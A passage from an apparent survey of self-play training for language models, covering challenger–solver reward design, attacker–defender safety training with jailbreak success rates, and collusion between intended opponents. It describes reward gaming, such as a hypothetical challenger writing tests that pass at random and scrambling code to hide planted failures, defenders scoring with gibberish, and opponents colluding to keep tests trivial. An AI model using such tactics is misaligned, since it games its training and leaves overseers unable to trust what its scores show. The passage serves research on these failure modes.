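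Selection can act on a difference in scores, but that doesn't guarantee that the losing side will catch up, and in Sims's runs it didn't always do so. The method also needs some failures to score better than others. If a proof checker rejects every attempt, for example, all the attempts get the same score, and there is no basis for selecting one over another.

### When the opponent writes the tasks

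When one side writes tasks and the other solves them, attempts often either pass or fail, with no partial credit. If the writer's reward is the share of attempts that fail, its best strategy is to write impossible tasks. The reward doesn't distinguish a hard task from a self-contradictory one, and self-contradictory tasks are easier to write.

An impossible task also teaches the solver nothing. Many language models learn by answering the same question several times. Training then strengthens the answers that scored above the group's average. If every answer fails, none is above average, so the model doesn't change. A Blue population has the same problem when every member has a fitness of 0.

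PAIRED, a method that Michael Dennis and colleagues published in 2020, addressed this by adding a second learner. A designer builds a maze, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, each try to cross it. The designer's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. Dennis and colleagues call this gap regret, because it estimates how much better the protagonist could have done. In an impossible maze both agents score zero, so the designer's reward is also zero. Its reward is highest for mazes that the antagonist can cross and the protagonist can't.

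The protagonist is still fully opposed to the other two, since their reward is the amount by which it falls short of the antagonist, but they can no longer gain from a task on which everybody fails. In theory, if all three settle at an equilibrium, the protagonist has the strategy that minimises its largest possible regret. They may not settle, though, and how informative the gap is depends on how good the antagonist is. For example, if both agents fail a maze that a better agent could cross, the designer earns nothing for it.

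Other systems use one learner and reward the writer for tasks of intermediate difficulty. In R-Zero, which Fan and colleagues reproduced, the reward is highest when 50% of the answers agree with the most common one. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula as $\min(s, 1-s)$, where $s is the share that agree. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that favors harder tasks. One model puts bugs into real software and then learns to repair them. A valid bug earns $1 - 1.8s$, where $s$ is now the share of repair attempts that succeed, but it earns −0.8 if all or none succeed.

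The table applies these rules to four tasks, with eight attempts by the learner and eight by a second, stronger learner. The R-Zero column is calculated assuming that answers agree only when they are correct.

| Task | Learner solves | Second learner solves | Reward for failure | PAIRED | R-Zero | Self-play SWE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Half-learned | 4 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.375 | **0.5** | 0.1 |
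| Hard | 1 | 5 | 0.875 | **0.5** | 0.125 | **0.775** |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0.125 | −0.8 |

The impossible task scores highest here only under the reward for failure. But the assumption behind the R-Zero column can fail. If four of the eight attempts at an unanswerable question happen to give the same wrong answer, the question earns the full 0.5.

### Adding a common interest to a language game

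In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) began with a fully opposed game. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, played both challenger and solver, using a special prompt when it had to write questions. A separate reward model scored the answers. The solver's reward was the score, and the challenger's was the negative of the average score for answers to its question. Training penalized both roles for moving away from the original model, partly to keep the challenger from writing meaningless strings.

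Because the scores were continuous, some bad answers still scored higher than others, so learning didn't stop for lack of differences in score. But in some experiments the game eventually turned into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver answered most questions in Python code, whether or not that helped, because the reward model scored code highly. The solver's opponent can also exploit the scoring, as when an attacker provokes gibberish because gibberish counts as a failure.

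To prevent this, they asked the original model to rate each question and answer from 0 to 7, with points for a clear task and a useful, well-written answer. They added this rating to both roles' rewards. If $R$ is the reward model's score and $Q$ is the quality rating, the solver receives $Q + R$ and the challenger receives $Q - R$, averaged over the answers to its question. In the split described at the start, $Q$ is the common-interest part and $R$ is the opposed part. The conflict over $R$ was as strong as before, but both roles lost reward when the exchange became nonsense. Kuba and colleagues report that training could then continue "effectively, indefinitely".

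GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the original model's on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. Ties count separately from wins, so the original model wins only about a third of the time against itself.

| Self-play started from | Win rate at the start | Zero-sum game | With quality reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | about 33% | 40.1% | 40.6% |
| A model already trained on Alpaca, an existing set of instructions | 40.9% | 40.0% | 43.1% |

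In the first row, the quality reward adds half a percentage point, or about four more wins in 805, which could easily be due to chance. The second row is more encouraging, because the zero-sum game made the model slightly worse and the quality reward made it better. Much of that improvement came from Vicuna, AlpacaEval's set of conversational questions, where the win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3%. The challenger tended to write questions of that kind. On Koala, which contains questions typical of chatbot users, the model got worse.

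These win rates also don't measure how well the remedy prevents collapse. The Python answers appeared with one reward model, but Kuba and colleagues used a more reliable one for the reported results. The zero-sum game in the first row evidently hadn't collapsed, since it improved the model almost as much as ordinary reinforcement learning on Alpaca did (40.9%).

### Challengers that win without teaching

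Aiming at an intermediate success rate rules out impossible tasks, but Wei and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable challenger could still earn its maximum reward from tasks that teach the solver nothing.

The first step is to find what the challenger is aiming at. Their reward seems to favour tasks with the lowest success rate above zero, but the system sees only eight attempts. A task that the solver can do once in a hundred tries will usually look impossible. If the true chance of success is $p$, all eight attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^8$, and the challenger's average reward for a valid task is

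$$1 - 1.8\,\big[\,p + (1-p)^8\,\big].$$

This is highest when $p$ is about 0.26. Wei and colleagues read the peak from a graph as around 0.2. The challenger's best strategy is therefore to produce tasks with that success rate by any means available.

If the challenger can write the tests, the simplest method is a test that ignores the solver's work and passes it at random 26% of the time. If the designer requires tests to give the same result every time they run on the same code, the challenger can instead compute a number from the solution's text and pass the solution if that number falls in a certain range. Different solutions still pass or fail as if by chance. If the designer also requires the original, correct program to pass, the challenger can make an exception for it.

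Fixing the tests in advance doesn't close the loophole either. The challenger can put the random failure into the program itself and scramble the rest of the code so that the solver can't find the failure. The solver's best response is then to leave the program unchanged. The challenger's strategy isn't strictly dominant, because the solver could lower the success rate by breaking something, but the solver has no reason to.

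A challenger with less freedom can still develop what Wei and colleagues call tunnel vision, where it picks one kind of task and adjusts a single setting to keep the difficulty right. For example, it can set multiplication problems with longer and longer numbers. It can also join several ordinary tasks together and require the solver to get all of them right. If the solver succeeds at each task 80% of the time, it completes a chain of six 26% of the time. When it improves to 90%, the challenger needs a chain of 13 to keep the difficulty about the same. The challenger keeps earning close to the maximum reward while the solver practises the same few skills.

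In Go, a player can win more often only by playing better, so more self-play should keep producing stronger players. But a challenger that gets better at earning its reward may teach the solver less, because the reward depends on the solver's success rate and not on what the solver learns. This can happen even though the challenger hits its target every time, unlike the problem in Fan and colleagues' theorem, where the challenger misses a moving target.

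Wei and colleagues propose three precautions:

- Base the tasks on large and varied real material, such as many software projects.
- Keep the challenger close to the strategy in its original instructions, and stop self-play before it finds the narrow ones.
- Don't rely on self-play to improve a model's use of human language, because two copies of a model can drift into a private language that works for them.

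The first precaution makes variety easier but doesn't remove the loopholes, since the scrambled-code strategy works in a real project too. The second probably helps more, but it limits the challenger's ability to adapt, which was the reason for training one.

The argument is theoretical, and Wei and colleagues don't report a challenger using any of the random-failure tricks. They point out that even a very capable model might not find these tricks if it didn't know how its training worked. Their system improved by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two tests of software repair. It also consistently outperformed a version that trained on bug reports and tests written or selected by people.

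The challenger's reward for difficulty seems to have contributed little to this. When Wei and colleagues rewarded the challenger only for producing valid bugs, regardless of how often the solver repaired them, the results were almost the same. They suspect that a single success rate from eight attempts is too noisy for the challenger to learn much from. But a solver trained only on bugs from an earlier self-play run did worse than one trained alongside the challenger. The benefit may come from fresh tasks, or from what the model learns by writing bugs, rather than from opposition between the roles. A challenger that hardly responds to the solver's results is also unlikely to discover how to exploit them.

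### Two remedies for plateaus

Something close to tunnel vision seems to occur in R-Zero. Li and colleagues trained it for five rounds instead of the usual three, and its scores ended lower than after round three. The smaller of two models lost nearly all of its early gain, and the larger lost less than a third. The table shows average scores on seven mathematics tests.

| Starting model | Method | Untrained | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
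|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | R-Zero | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| | R-Diverse | 42.6 | 50.7 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | R-Zero | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 |
| | R-Diverse | 49.2 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

Li and colleagues attribute the decline to repetition. R-Zero penalises similar questions, but it compares only their wording, and only within the current batch. A challenger can avoid the penalty by reusing questions from earlier rounds or by changing the story around the same calculation, such as turning a problem about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels. When GPT-4o compared new questions with the most similar old ones, it judged 71% to be repeats at first and 84% later, while R-Zero's own measure of repetition fell.

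R-Diverse closes both loopholes. A second model translates each question into a short Python program that would solve it, with variables in place of the chickens and cars. The system penalises the challenger if the program is too similar to others in the batch or to those stored from earlier rounds. It also mixes old questions into the solver's training so that the solver doesn't forget them. With these changes, the share of repeats fell from 59% to 53%.

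On the 4B model, removing the memory of earlier rounds lowered the final average by 3.0 points, and removing the comparison of programs lowered it by 2.1. Both reduced versions still scored above R-Zero's best result, so either component alone seems to prevent most of the decline. However, the 8B model's score on the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, fell from 16.7 before training to 12.2 after.

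R-Diverse's challenger also kept its questions near the target of a 50% success rate. With GPT-4o's answers taken as correct, solvers correctly answered between 47% and 51% of the questions written for them. The success rate can stay near 50% while the questions cover new ground, but a challenger that repeats itself can aim for the same rate, so difficulty alone doesn't show whether a solver is still learning anything new.

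In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) instead judged whether each task was worth practising. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 3,323 theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every proof. For each theorem the solver hadn't yet proved, a writer produced a simpler, related one. A third role, the Guide, scored how relevant the new problem was and how cleanly it was stated. All three roles started from the same model.

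The writer's reward was the Guide's score multiplied by a difficulty score, so a problem that the Guide rated zero earned nothing, however well its difficulty suited the solver. The difficulty score was zero for problems that nobody solved and for the easiest 30%. Kuba and colleagues instead added their quality rating to the challenger's reward, so a challenger could make up for a poor question by making it harder.

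Bailey and colleagues trained for about 200 rounds, far more than in most earlier work. They also fitted a curve to the share of theorems solved and used it to estimate where each method would level off.

| Source of practice problems | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary reinforcement learning) | Baseline |
| A trained writer that doesn't see the unsolved theorems | No better than the baseline |
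| An untrained writer | Above the baseline, below the two methods that follow |
| A trained writer that sees the unsolved theorems | 65.5% |
| The same writer with the Guide | 67.1% |

The full method's ceiling was 7% higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning. After 6.3 million attempts, the 7B model had proved more of the theorems than a related model with 671 billion parameters proved with four tries at each. Over the whole run, it proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved.

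The Guide accounts for a small part of this. Its advantage is 1.6 percentage points, just above the 1.1 that Bailey and colleagues treat as uncertain. Showing the writer the unsolved theorems seems to have mattered more, since a writer that didn't see them and had no Guide didn't help.

The Guide's effect on the problems was much larger. Without it, the writer came to write long statements made of alternatives joined by "or". These made up over 80% of its problems, compared with less than 10% of the original theorems, and its conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Such problems had the right difficulty, and the solver could prove more of them than of the problems written under the Guide, but they didn't help it prove the target theorems.

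An untrained writer can't learn to exploit its reward, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem it wrote, which left less useful practice. DARC's fixed challenger has the same limitation.

Disengagement can also start on the solver's side. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, its answers lost nearly all their variety. The solver then tended to solve a problem either in all eight attempts or in none. The writer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning, and the system levelled off where CISPO alone would have. With another training method, the solver's answers stayed varied and the writer kept improving. A self-play system therefore needs some variation in the solver's results on the same task, as well as tasks of the right difficulty.

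The two remedies address different faults. R-Diverse needs no list of target problems, but it can allow questions that are new yet pointless, such as a theorem with ten unnecessary alternatives. The Guide can detect such questions, but it needs target problems for comparison and doesn't directly penalise repetition. The reported gains don't show which remedy works better, because one study measured performance on general mathematics tests over five rounds and the other measured success at proving a fixed set of theorems over about 200 rounds.

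The Guide also relies on human judgement. Bailey and colleagues read the problems generated in a long trial run, looked for flaws, and wrote the Guide's instructions to penalise them. The Guide didn't change during training. Its scores stayed high and the problems stayed readable for all 200 rounds, so the writer didn't learn to exploit its scoring. Bailey and colleagues still expect harder targets to require a Guide that learns, because the problems that make useful practice will change as the solver improves.

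## Should an attacker and a defender model have exactly opposite rewards?

Safety training for language models can pair two models, much like the challenger and solver. An attacker model rewrites requests to make a defender model misbehave, and the defender learns to respond well. Researchers train the two together because a defender trained on a fixed list of attacks may still fail against new ones. They disagree about whether the attacker's reward should be the exact negative of the defender's, which is called pure-adversary scoring, or a separate goal under which some outcomes are bad for both.

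Self-RedTeam (June 2025) gives the attacker and defender almost exactly opposite rewards, while AdvGame (December 2025) deliberately avoids doing so. Both train on benign requests as well as harmful ones, because a defender that refused everything would be safe but useless.

### What exact opposition guarantees

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker disguises a harmful request or makes a benign one look suspicious, and the defender answers the rewritten request. A classifier then judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.

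The defender gains $h$ for a harmless answer and loses $h$ for a harmful one. It also gains $r$ for refusing a harmful request or answering a benign one, and loses $r$ for answering a harmful request or refusing a benign one. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's total.

Liu and colleagues analyze a simplified version of this game in which an unsafe answer gives the defender −1, a plain refusal gives 0, and a safe, useful answer can give more. They prove that if the two players reach an equilibrium, the defender answers every possible prompt safely.

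Suppose that at equilibrium the defender answered one prompt unsafely. The attacker could send that prompt every time, and the defender would always get −1. The attacker's equilibrium strategy must do at least that well, so the defender must already average −1. But the defender could get 0 by refusing everything, so this can't be an equilibrium.

The attacker's reward matters here because an equilibrium requires the defender to give good answers only to the prompts the attacker sends. If an unsent prompt would draw an unsafe answer, an attacker with the opposite reward would gain by switching to it, while an attacker with a different goal might not. If the defender gives the best available answer to every prompt, sent or unsent, the guarantee no longer requires opposite rewards, because refusing is always better for the defender than answering unsafely. *MAGIC* (2026), a later system with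 separate attacker and defender models, aims for this stronger kind of equilibrium.

The theorem doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. "Safe" also means only safe according to the judge. The proof assumes that the defender has one fixed answer to each prompt, but language models usually pick their answers partly at random. For them, the argument shows only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0. A defender that scores 1 nine times out of ten and −1 for an unsafe answer the tenth time still meets this condition, with an average of 0.8.

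#### The extra reward terms

The game Liu and colleagues train on is only approximately zero-sum. Both roles earn a bonus for writing their reasoning and answer in the required format. The attacker earns another bonus for keeping the original request's purpose, whether harmful or benign.

Liu and colleagues treat these bonuses as soft versions of rules about which strategies each side may use, and argue that the theorem applies unchanged once the rules are strict. The proof needs some repair, however, because it uses an attacker that always sends the same prompt and a defender that refuses everything, while the rules require the attacker to keep producing benign prompts and forbid the defender from refusing them. A defender that refuses only harmful requests could replace the one that refuses everything, provided it can tell which requests are harmful.

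*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) quantifies "approximately zero-sum" for a similar game. It splits the rewards into an opposed part and a common part, as in the hot-dog example. If neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy in the real game, neither can gain more than ε + Δ in the purely opposed one, where Δ reflects how much the common part can vary. Small bonuses therefore weaken the equilibrium only slightly. This result, too, concerns the rewards and not whether training converges.

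### When gibberish counts as a win

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGame, which trains separate attacker and defender models on the grounds that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted is unsafe to deploy as a defender. Separate weights may also make it harder for the two roles to collude.

Its defender should comply with benign requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe, related information instead of the dangerous details. Paulus and colleagues object to giving the attacker the negative of this reward because the attacker could then win by provoking gibberish, which is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer. For example, their judge scores deflection from 0 to 10 and is instructed to give both unreadable replies and direct answers to the harmful request a score from 0 to 2.

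Their alternative is to swap the goals. On a harmful request, the defender earns reward for deflecting and the attacker for getting the defender to comply. On a benign request, the defender earns reward for complying and the attacker for getting it to deflect. Neither side then earns anything for gibberish. Kuba and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by adding a quality rating to both roles' rewards.

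The table compares the attacker's reward for three replies to a harmful request. The numbers are invented but follow each system's rules, with $h = 1$ and $r = 0.5$ for Self-RedTeam.

| Defender's reply | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame's judge, negated | AdvGame, goals swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | −1.5 | −4 | 0 |
| Gibberish | −0.5 | **−1** | 0 |
| Harmful answer | **1.5** | **−1** | **9** |

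The objection is right about negating AdvGame's own judge, but it applies much less to Self-RedTeam, where gibberish from the defender normally counts as a harmless non-refusal. The attacker therefore still does much better by getting a harmful answer. On a benign request, the defender even gets the full reward for gibberish.

That creates the opposite weakness, because the defender's reward doesn't measure whether its answers are good. Liu and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of following instructions, fell from 36.9% to 21.0% after self-play. The win rate was 38.1% when they mixed in ordinary training on good answers. Training only the defender, against fixed attacks, lowered the win rate almost as much, to 22.5%, so the opposed attacker probably wasn't the cause.

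With exactly opposite rewards, no outcome can be bad for both models. Gibberish has to favour one of them or count as a draw, and the wrong choice rewards one of them for producing it. Swapping the goals, so that one model is scored on compliance and the other on deflection, avoids this choice because gibberish can score low on both. If every reply that scored high on one goal scored correspondingly low on the other, the swapped game would also be zero-sum. The two designs therefore differ mainly on replies that do badly on both goals.

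Paulus and colleagues also argue that the defender's best reply to a given request doesn't depend on the attacker's strategy, so the attacker's reward would affect only which requests the defender practises on. But the calculation assumes the defender knows the original request, while the trained defender sees only the rewritten one. If the same wording could come from either a harmful or a benign request, the best reply depends on how often the attacker uses it for each.

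### Results on the same starting model

Paulus and colleagues compared the systems on Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model. In the table, attack success is the percentage of disguised harmful requests that led to a harmful answer. AdvGame-GRPO is a variant that, like Self-RedTeam, trains on numerical scores instead of comparisons between pairs of answers.

| Measure | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame-GRPO | AdvGame |
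|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 14.9 | **4.7** |
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 22.3 | **8.5** |
| Attack success, DAN | 36.3 | 36.3 | 31.7 | **10.3** |
| Attack success, WildGuardTest | 38.6 | 22.0 | 8.0 | **1.2** |
| Benign requests answered, WildJailbreak | **100.0** | 98.4 | 93.6 | 94.4 |
| Benign requests answered, XSTest | 82.4 | 82.8 | **85.2** | 81.2 |
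| Following instructions, IFBench | 29.4 | 25.9 | 29.3 | **30.7** |
| Quality of open-ended answers, Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 52.2 | 51.5 | **61.3** |

AdvGame was the safest on all four tests and kept most of the model's usefulness, although its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 29.9 to 27.6. It also refused about one in eighteen of WildJailbreak's benign requests, all of which the original model had answered.

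AdvGame also resisted most attacks designed for the finished model better than Self-RedTeam did. Two attack programs that write readable prompts succeeded 7.2% and 10.0% of the time against AdvGame, compared with 37.2% and 40.3% against Self-RedTeam. A third, which produces unreadable strings, succeeded slightly more often against AdvGame (25.3%) than against Self-RedTeam (23.4%). AdvGame's attacker never produces such strings during training because the training keeps its prompts close to ordinary language.

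Refusals rose much more on Llama-3.1-8B, where AdvGame's compliance with WildJailbreak's benign requests dropped from 98.8% to 69.9%. Paulus and colleagues suspect that the Llama attacker was too weak to produce a wide range of harmless requests that look suspicious. They measured 72.8% compliance for a Self-RedTeam model they had trained themselves, while Liu and colleagues report 93.6% for their own Self-RedTeam model.

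The results for Qwen also differ. Liu and colleagues found that Self-RedTeam lowered attack success on DAN from 39.0% to 22.2%, while Paulus and colleagues found no change. The two groups used different judges, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

### What made AdvGame safer?

AdvGame's lead over Self-RedTeam doesn't show that partly opposed rewards are better, because the two methods also differ in whether the roles share weights, how the judge works and which algorithm updates the models. Each AdvGame run could also take up to 48 hours on 16 GPUs (768 GPU-hours), while Self-RedTeam's runs took two to four hours on four GPUs of the same type (about 8 to 16 GPU-hours).

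AdvGame-GRPO is the closest comparison because its training algorithm resembles Self-RedTeam's, but it changes both the reward and the sharing of weights. On HarmBench, these two changes account for only 1.9 of the 12.1 points separating Self-RedTeam from AdvGame. The other 10.2 came from changing the judge and algorithm without changing the goals. The reward and weight-sharing changes account for a larger share on the other three tests, including 18.8 of 32.6 points on WildJailbreak and 14.0 of 20.8 on WildGuardTest.

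Paulus and colleagues then removed parts of the full system one at a time.

| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| The attacker doesn't learn to attack better | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| The judge scores each answer separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| The latest models write the training text | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

AdvGame normally generates its training text with a moving average of each model's recent versions, which changes more slowly than the latest version. Without that average, attacks succeeded more often against AdvGame than against Self-RedTeam on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, even though the attacker and defender were still separate models with swapped goals. So the reward design and separate models alone don't explain AdvGame's results.

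Little of the HarmBench improvement needed an adapting opponent. The untrained attacker in the table learned only to format its output correctly, yet attack success still fell from 31.6% to 5.1%. Training the attacker mattered more on WildJailbreak, where it roughly halved the remaining failures. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with their 14-billion-parameter model. Compared with training on fixed attacks, self-play lowered attack success from 8.4% to 6.4% on HarmBench and from 50.5% to 37.2% on WildJailbreak, but made no difference on DAN.

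None of these tests rules out the gibberish problem. An attacker with a badly chosen reward could be worse for the defender than one that never learns. Paulus and colleagues predict that giving the attacker the negative of the defender's reward would not produce a robust defender, but they report no run that tests this.

### Opposite rewards in later systems

Several systems from 2026 show that separate models can learn from exactly opposed rewards. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) give each reply a score $a$, from 0 to 1, for how fully it carries out a harmful request. The attacker's main reward is $a$, and the defender's is $1-a$. The attacker also earns a reward for well-written prompts. On benign requests, the attacker isn't involved, and the defender is rewarded for being helpful.

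Bullwinkel and colleagues also used Qwen2.5-7B as the defender. Attack success on HarmBench fell to 8.1% with an attacker of the same size and to 4.7% with a 14-billion-parameter attacker, the same as AdvGame's result. But they took AdvGame's figures from Paulus and colleagues' paper, where the original model's attack success rate was 31.6%, while in Bullwinkel and colleagues' own tests it was 18.8%. Relative to each paper's starting rate, AdvGame reduced attack success by 85%, and the opposed rewards reduced it by 57% with the smaller attacker and 75% with the larger one.

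With the smaller attacker, compliance on XSTest stayed at 95.6%. Compliance with WildJailbreak's benign requests fell from 99.2% to 95.6% with the smaller attacker and to 88.8% with the larger one, so the safer defender again refused more of them.

A gibberish reply earns this attacker almost nothing, because the reply must be on topic for the attacker to score. But the defender could earn full reward on a harmful request by writing something the judge can't score. Bullwinkel and colleagues closed one loophole by giving the defender zero when it answers an English request largely in a non-Latin script. As in Self-RedTeam, which side benefits from a nonsensical reply depends on how the judge scores it.

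Paulus and colleagues had found GRPO unstable, but Bullwinkel and colleagues trained with it successfully. They first trained the attacker alone because the defender otherwise dominated, much as in disengagement. Across three runs of their full method, the standard deviation was 1.2 points on HarmBench and 5.4 on WildJailbreak. If AdvGame varies as much, its trained attacker's 0.4-point advantage on HarmBench could easily be chance, and its 8.1-point advantage on WildJailbreak is weak evidence at best.

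*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses exactly opposite rewards to train agents that use tools. The defender gains or loses 1 point for safety and 1 point for completing the legitimate part of its task. The attacker designs the task and receives the negative of the defender's average score over several attempts. On Agent-SafetyBench, a test of such agents, the attack success rate was 49.1% for the original model, 31.0% after training against a fixed attacker, and 22.9% when the attacker was trained as well.

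Here the attacker can earn the maximum reward from a task that the defender fails on every attempt, but such a task teaches the defender nothing, as in the last section. Wang and colleagues kept the rewards the same but trained both models with more weight on tasks where the defender's results varied. This lowered attack success to 17.8% and raised accuracy on ALFWorld, a test of planning household tasks, from 36.7% to 43.7%. Their results support keeping the rewards opposed while limiting how much the models learn from uninformative tasks.

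The gibberish objection doesn't address one argument for exact opposition. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), which also uses one model in both roles, sets attack and defence rewards that always add up to the same total. Its stated reason is to prevent degenerate solutions in which both rewards rise together. Swapped goals carry some of that risk, because a reply that the judge rated as both compliant and a good deflection would earn rewards for both sides.

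Other systems keep the main rewards opposed and add further rewards for the attacker alone. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) rewards attacks that preserve the request's meaning, work on several defenders and differ from one another. *DACE* (2026) adds a reward for variety because attackers in games like MAGIC's tend to settle on a few successful strategies, and it replays old attacks because defenders forget them. A repetitive attacker is a problem under either reward design because the defender then practises on too few kinds of request.

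None of these studies compares fully and partly opposed rewards while keeping everything else the same. Making this comparison in AdvGame would require only one change, which is to have the attacker prefer whichever reply the defender's judge rejects.

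## When do intended opponents end up cooperating?

Intended opponents can end up colluding when both are rewarded for contests in which neither tests the other. Each side raises its fitness by keeping the contests easy, drawn or uninformative, so the contests stop exposing weaknesses. The two sides don't need to plan this or agree to it. Collusion differs from disengagement, in which one side wins every contest, because both sides do well.

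Suppose a solver writes a program and a tester writes tests for it. The solver's reward is the share of tests that the program passes, and the tester's reward is the share that the program fails. Every program passes trivial tests, but a careful program passes 80% of hard tests and a sloppy one passes 20%. Writing a careful program or hard tests reduces the writer's reward by 0.1, which stands for the extra work or the greater risk of a mistake.

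| Program | Tests | Solver | Tester | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sloppy | Trivial | 1.0 | 0.0 | **1.0** |
| Sloppy | Hard | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Careful | Trivial | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Careful | Hard | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

With separate rewards, the tester earns more by writing hard tests, whichever program the solver chooses. The solver then does better with a careful program, so the two end up in the bottom row.

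If the solver and tester each receive the sum of both rewards instead, the test results cancel out, because each failed test lowers the solver's reward by as much as it raises the tester's. Only the deductions for writing programs and tests then affect the total. Both sides avoid those deductions and settle in the top row, where a sloppy program fails no tests.

Giving each side the sum of both rewards is the same as setting the coupling weight λ to −1. Careful programs and hard tests are stable as long as each side weights the other's reward at less than 50% of its own (λ above −0.5). Sloppy programs and trivial tests become stable only when that weight exceeds 87.5% (λ below −0.875). For most of the range in between, the two sides keep switching strategies, because trivial tests make sloppy programs worthwhile and sloppy programs make hard tests worthwhile again.

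Cooperation between nominal opponents counts as collusion only when it defeats the purpose of the contest. Tampuu's Pong agents kept the ball in play when both lost a point for a miss by either one, and Kumar's two factions raised their own scores by contributing to the shared pot. In both cases, the rewards explicitly favoured cooperation. The shared total in the tester-solver game also explicitly favours trivial tests, but these are collusion because the designer set up the contest to get working programs.

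### Mediocre stable states

Early programs that learned games by playing themselves often repeated the same kinds of game and lost to opponents who played differently. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon was an exception. It learned backgammon through self-play and became one of the best players in the world.

Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, suspected that the game itself contributed more to the success of Tesauro's backgammon program than his learning algorithm did. They replaced the algorithm with a much simpler one, which adds random noise to a neural network's 3,980 weights and plays the altered copy against the original. In the first version, a challenger that won more than half the games replaced the champion. The networks improved quickly and then "sank into mediocrity".

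Pollack and Blair blamed luck, since a few games of backgammon can't show which of two similar players is better. They made both players use the same dice rolls in paired games, moved the champion's weights only 5% towards those of a winning challenger, and gradually required clearer wins. Their best networks won about 45% of games against Pubeval, a moderately good public program. They believed this matched Tesauro's 1992 networks, but Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”*, tested those networks against Pubeval and found them substantially better.

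Pollack and Blair described learning as a game to explain why self-play had worked in backgammon but failed in other games. A teacher looks for a student's weaknesses, and the student tries to avoid correction. The teacher may ask questions that are too easy if their rewards rise together, or too hard if their rewards are opposed. In self-play, each player is the other's teacher, and the two can settle into what Pollack and Blair call a mediocre stable state, in which neither corrects the other. The players might aim for draws, stick to one style of play, or take turns losing on purpose.

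Intended opponents can end up cooperating even in a zero-sum game, because the points in a single game don't determine survival. Pollack and Blair's champion kept its weights unless a challenger beat it clearly, which at first meant winning three games out of four. A champion that held every challenger to an even result would survive indefinitely without improving.

Blair and Pollack, in *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, describe a feedback loop that could narrow the range of positions that players reach. If most players in a population steer towards one kind of position, selection favours skill in those positions, even at the expense of skill elsewhere. Players with that skill then do best by steering towards the same positions again. A second population can break the loop by becoming good at these positions too, which removes the advantage of choosing them. But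 if the second population also steers towards them, each population gives the other a reason to keep doing so.

Pollack and Blair inferred collusion from the failures of self-play in other games. They didn't observe it in their own runs, where they attributed the stall to luck and drift. They argued that backgammon prevents collusion because draws are impossible, the dice keep leading players into new positions, and a deliberately bad move doesn't guarantee the opponent a win.

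They did measure how often the side that was behind could still win. They took positions from games their network had played against itself and played each one out 200 times with different dice. While the two sides' pieces could still block or hit each other, the chance of winning typically stayed between 15% and 85%. Losing on purpose would therefore be unreliable in backgammon, but this doesn't show that players would collude if it were reliable. A direct test would run the same learner on versions of a game with and without these features.

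Draws are weak evidence of collusion. In tic-tac-toe, two perfect players always draw, so a long run of draws could mean either that the agents have mastered the game or that they have stopped testing each other.

Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack also studied mediocre stable states in 1998. One population generated strings of symbols, and two others tried to predict them. Generators scored by being predictable to one population and unpredictable to the other, so they cooperated with the first and competed against the second. Subtle changes to the game's rules determined whether an arms race developed.

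Later authors use the term "mediocre stable state" more broadly. Komosinski's lecture slides, *Cooperative and competitive coevolution*, apply it to any poor but lasting condition. *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) applies it to populations that keep returning to the same few solutions, which can look like competition. Neither definition requires both sides to benefit, so a reported mediocre stable state isn't necessarily collusion.

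### When one model writes the program and its tests

A language model that writes code can act as both tester and solver. Developers often train these models on unit tests, each of which runs a program on one input and checks the answer. Even carefully curated collections usually have only three to five tests per question, so a wrong program can pass by luck. Letting the model write more tests is an obvious way to catch such programs.

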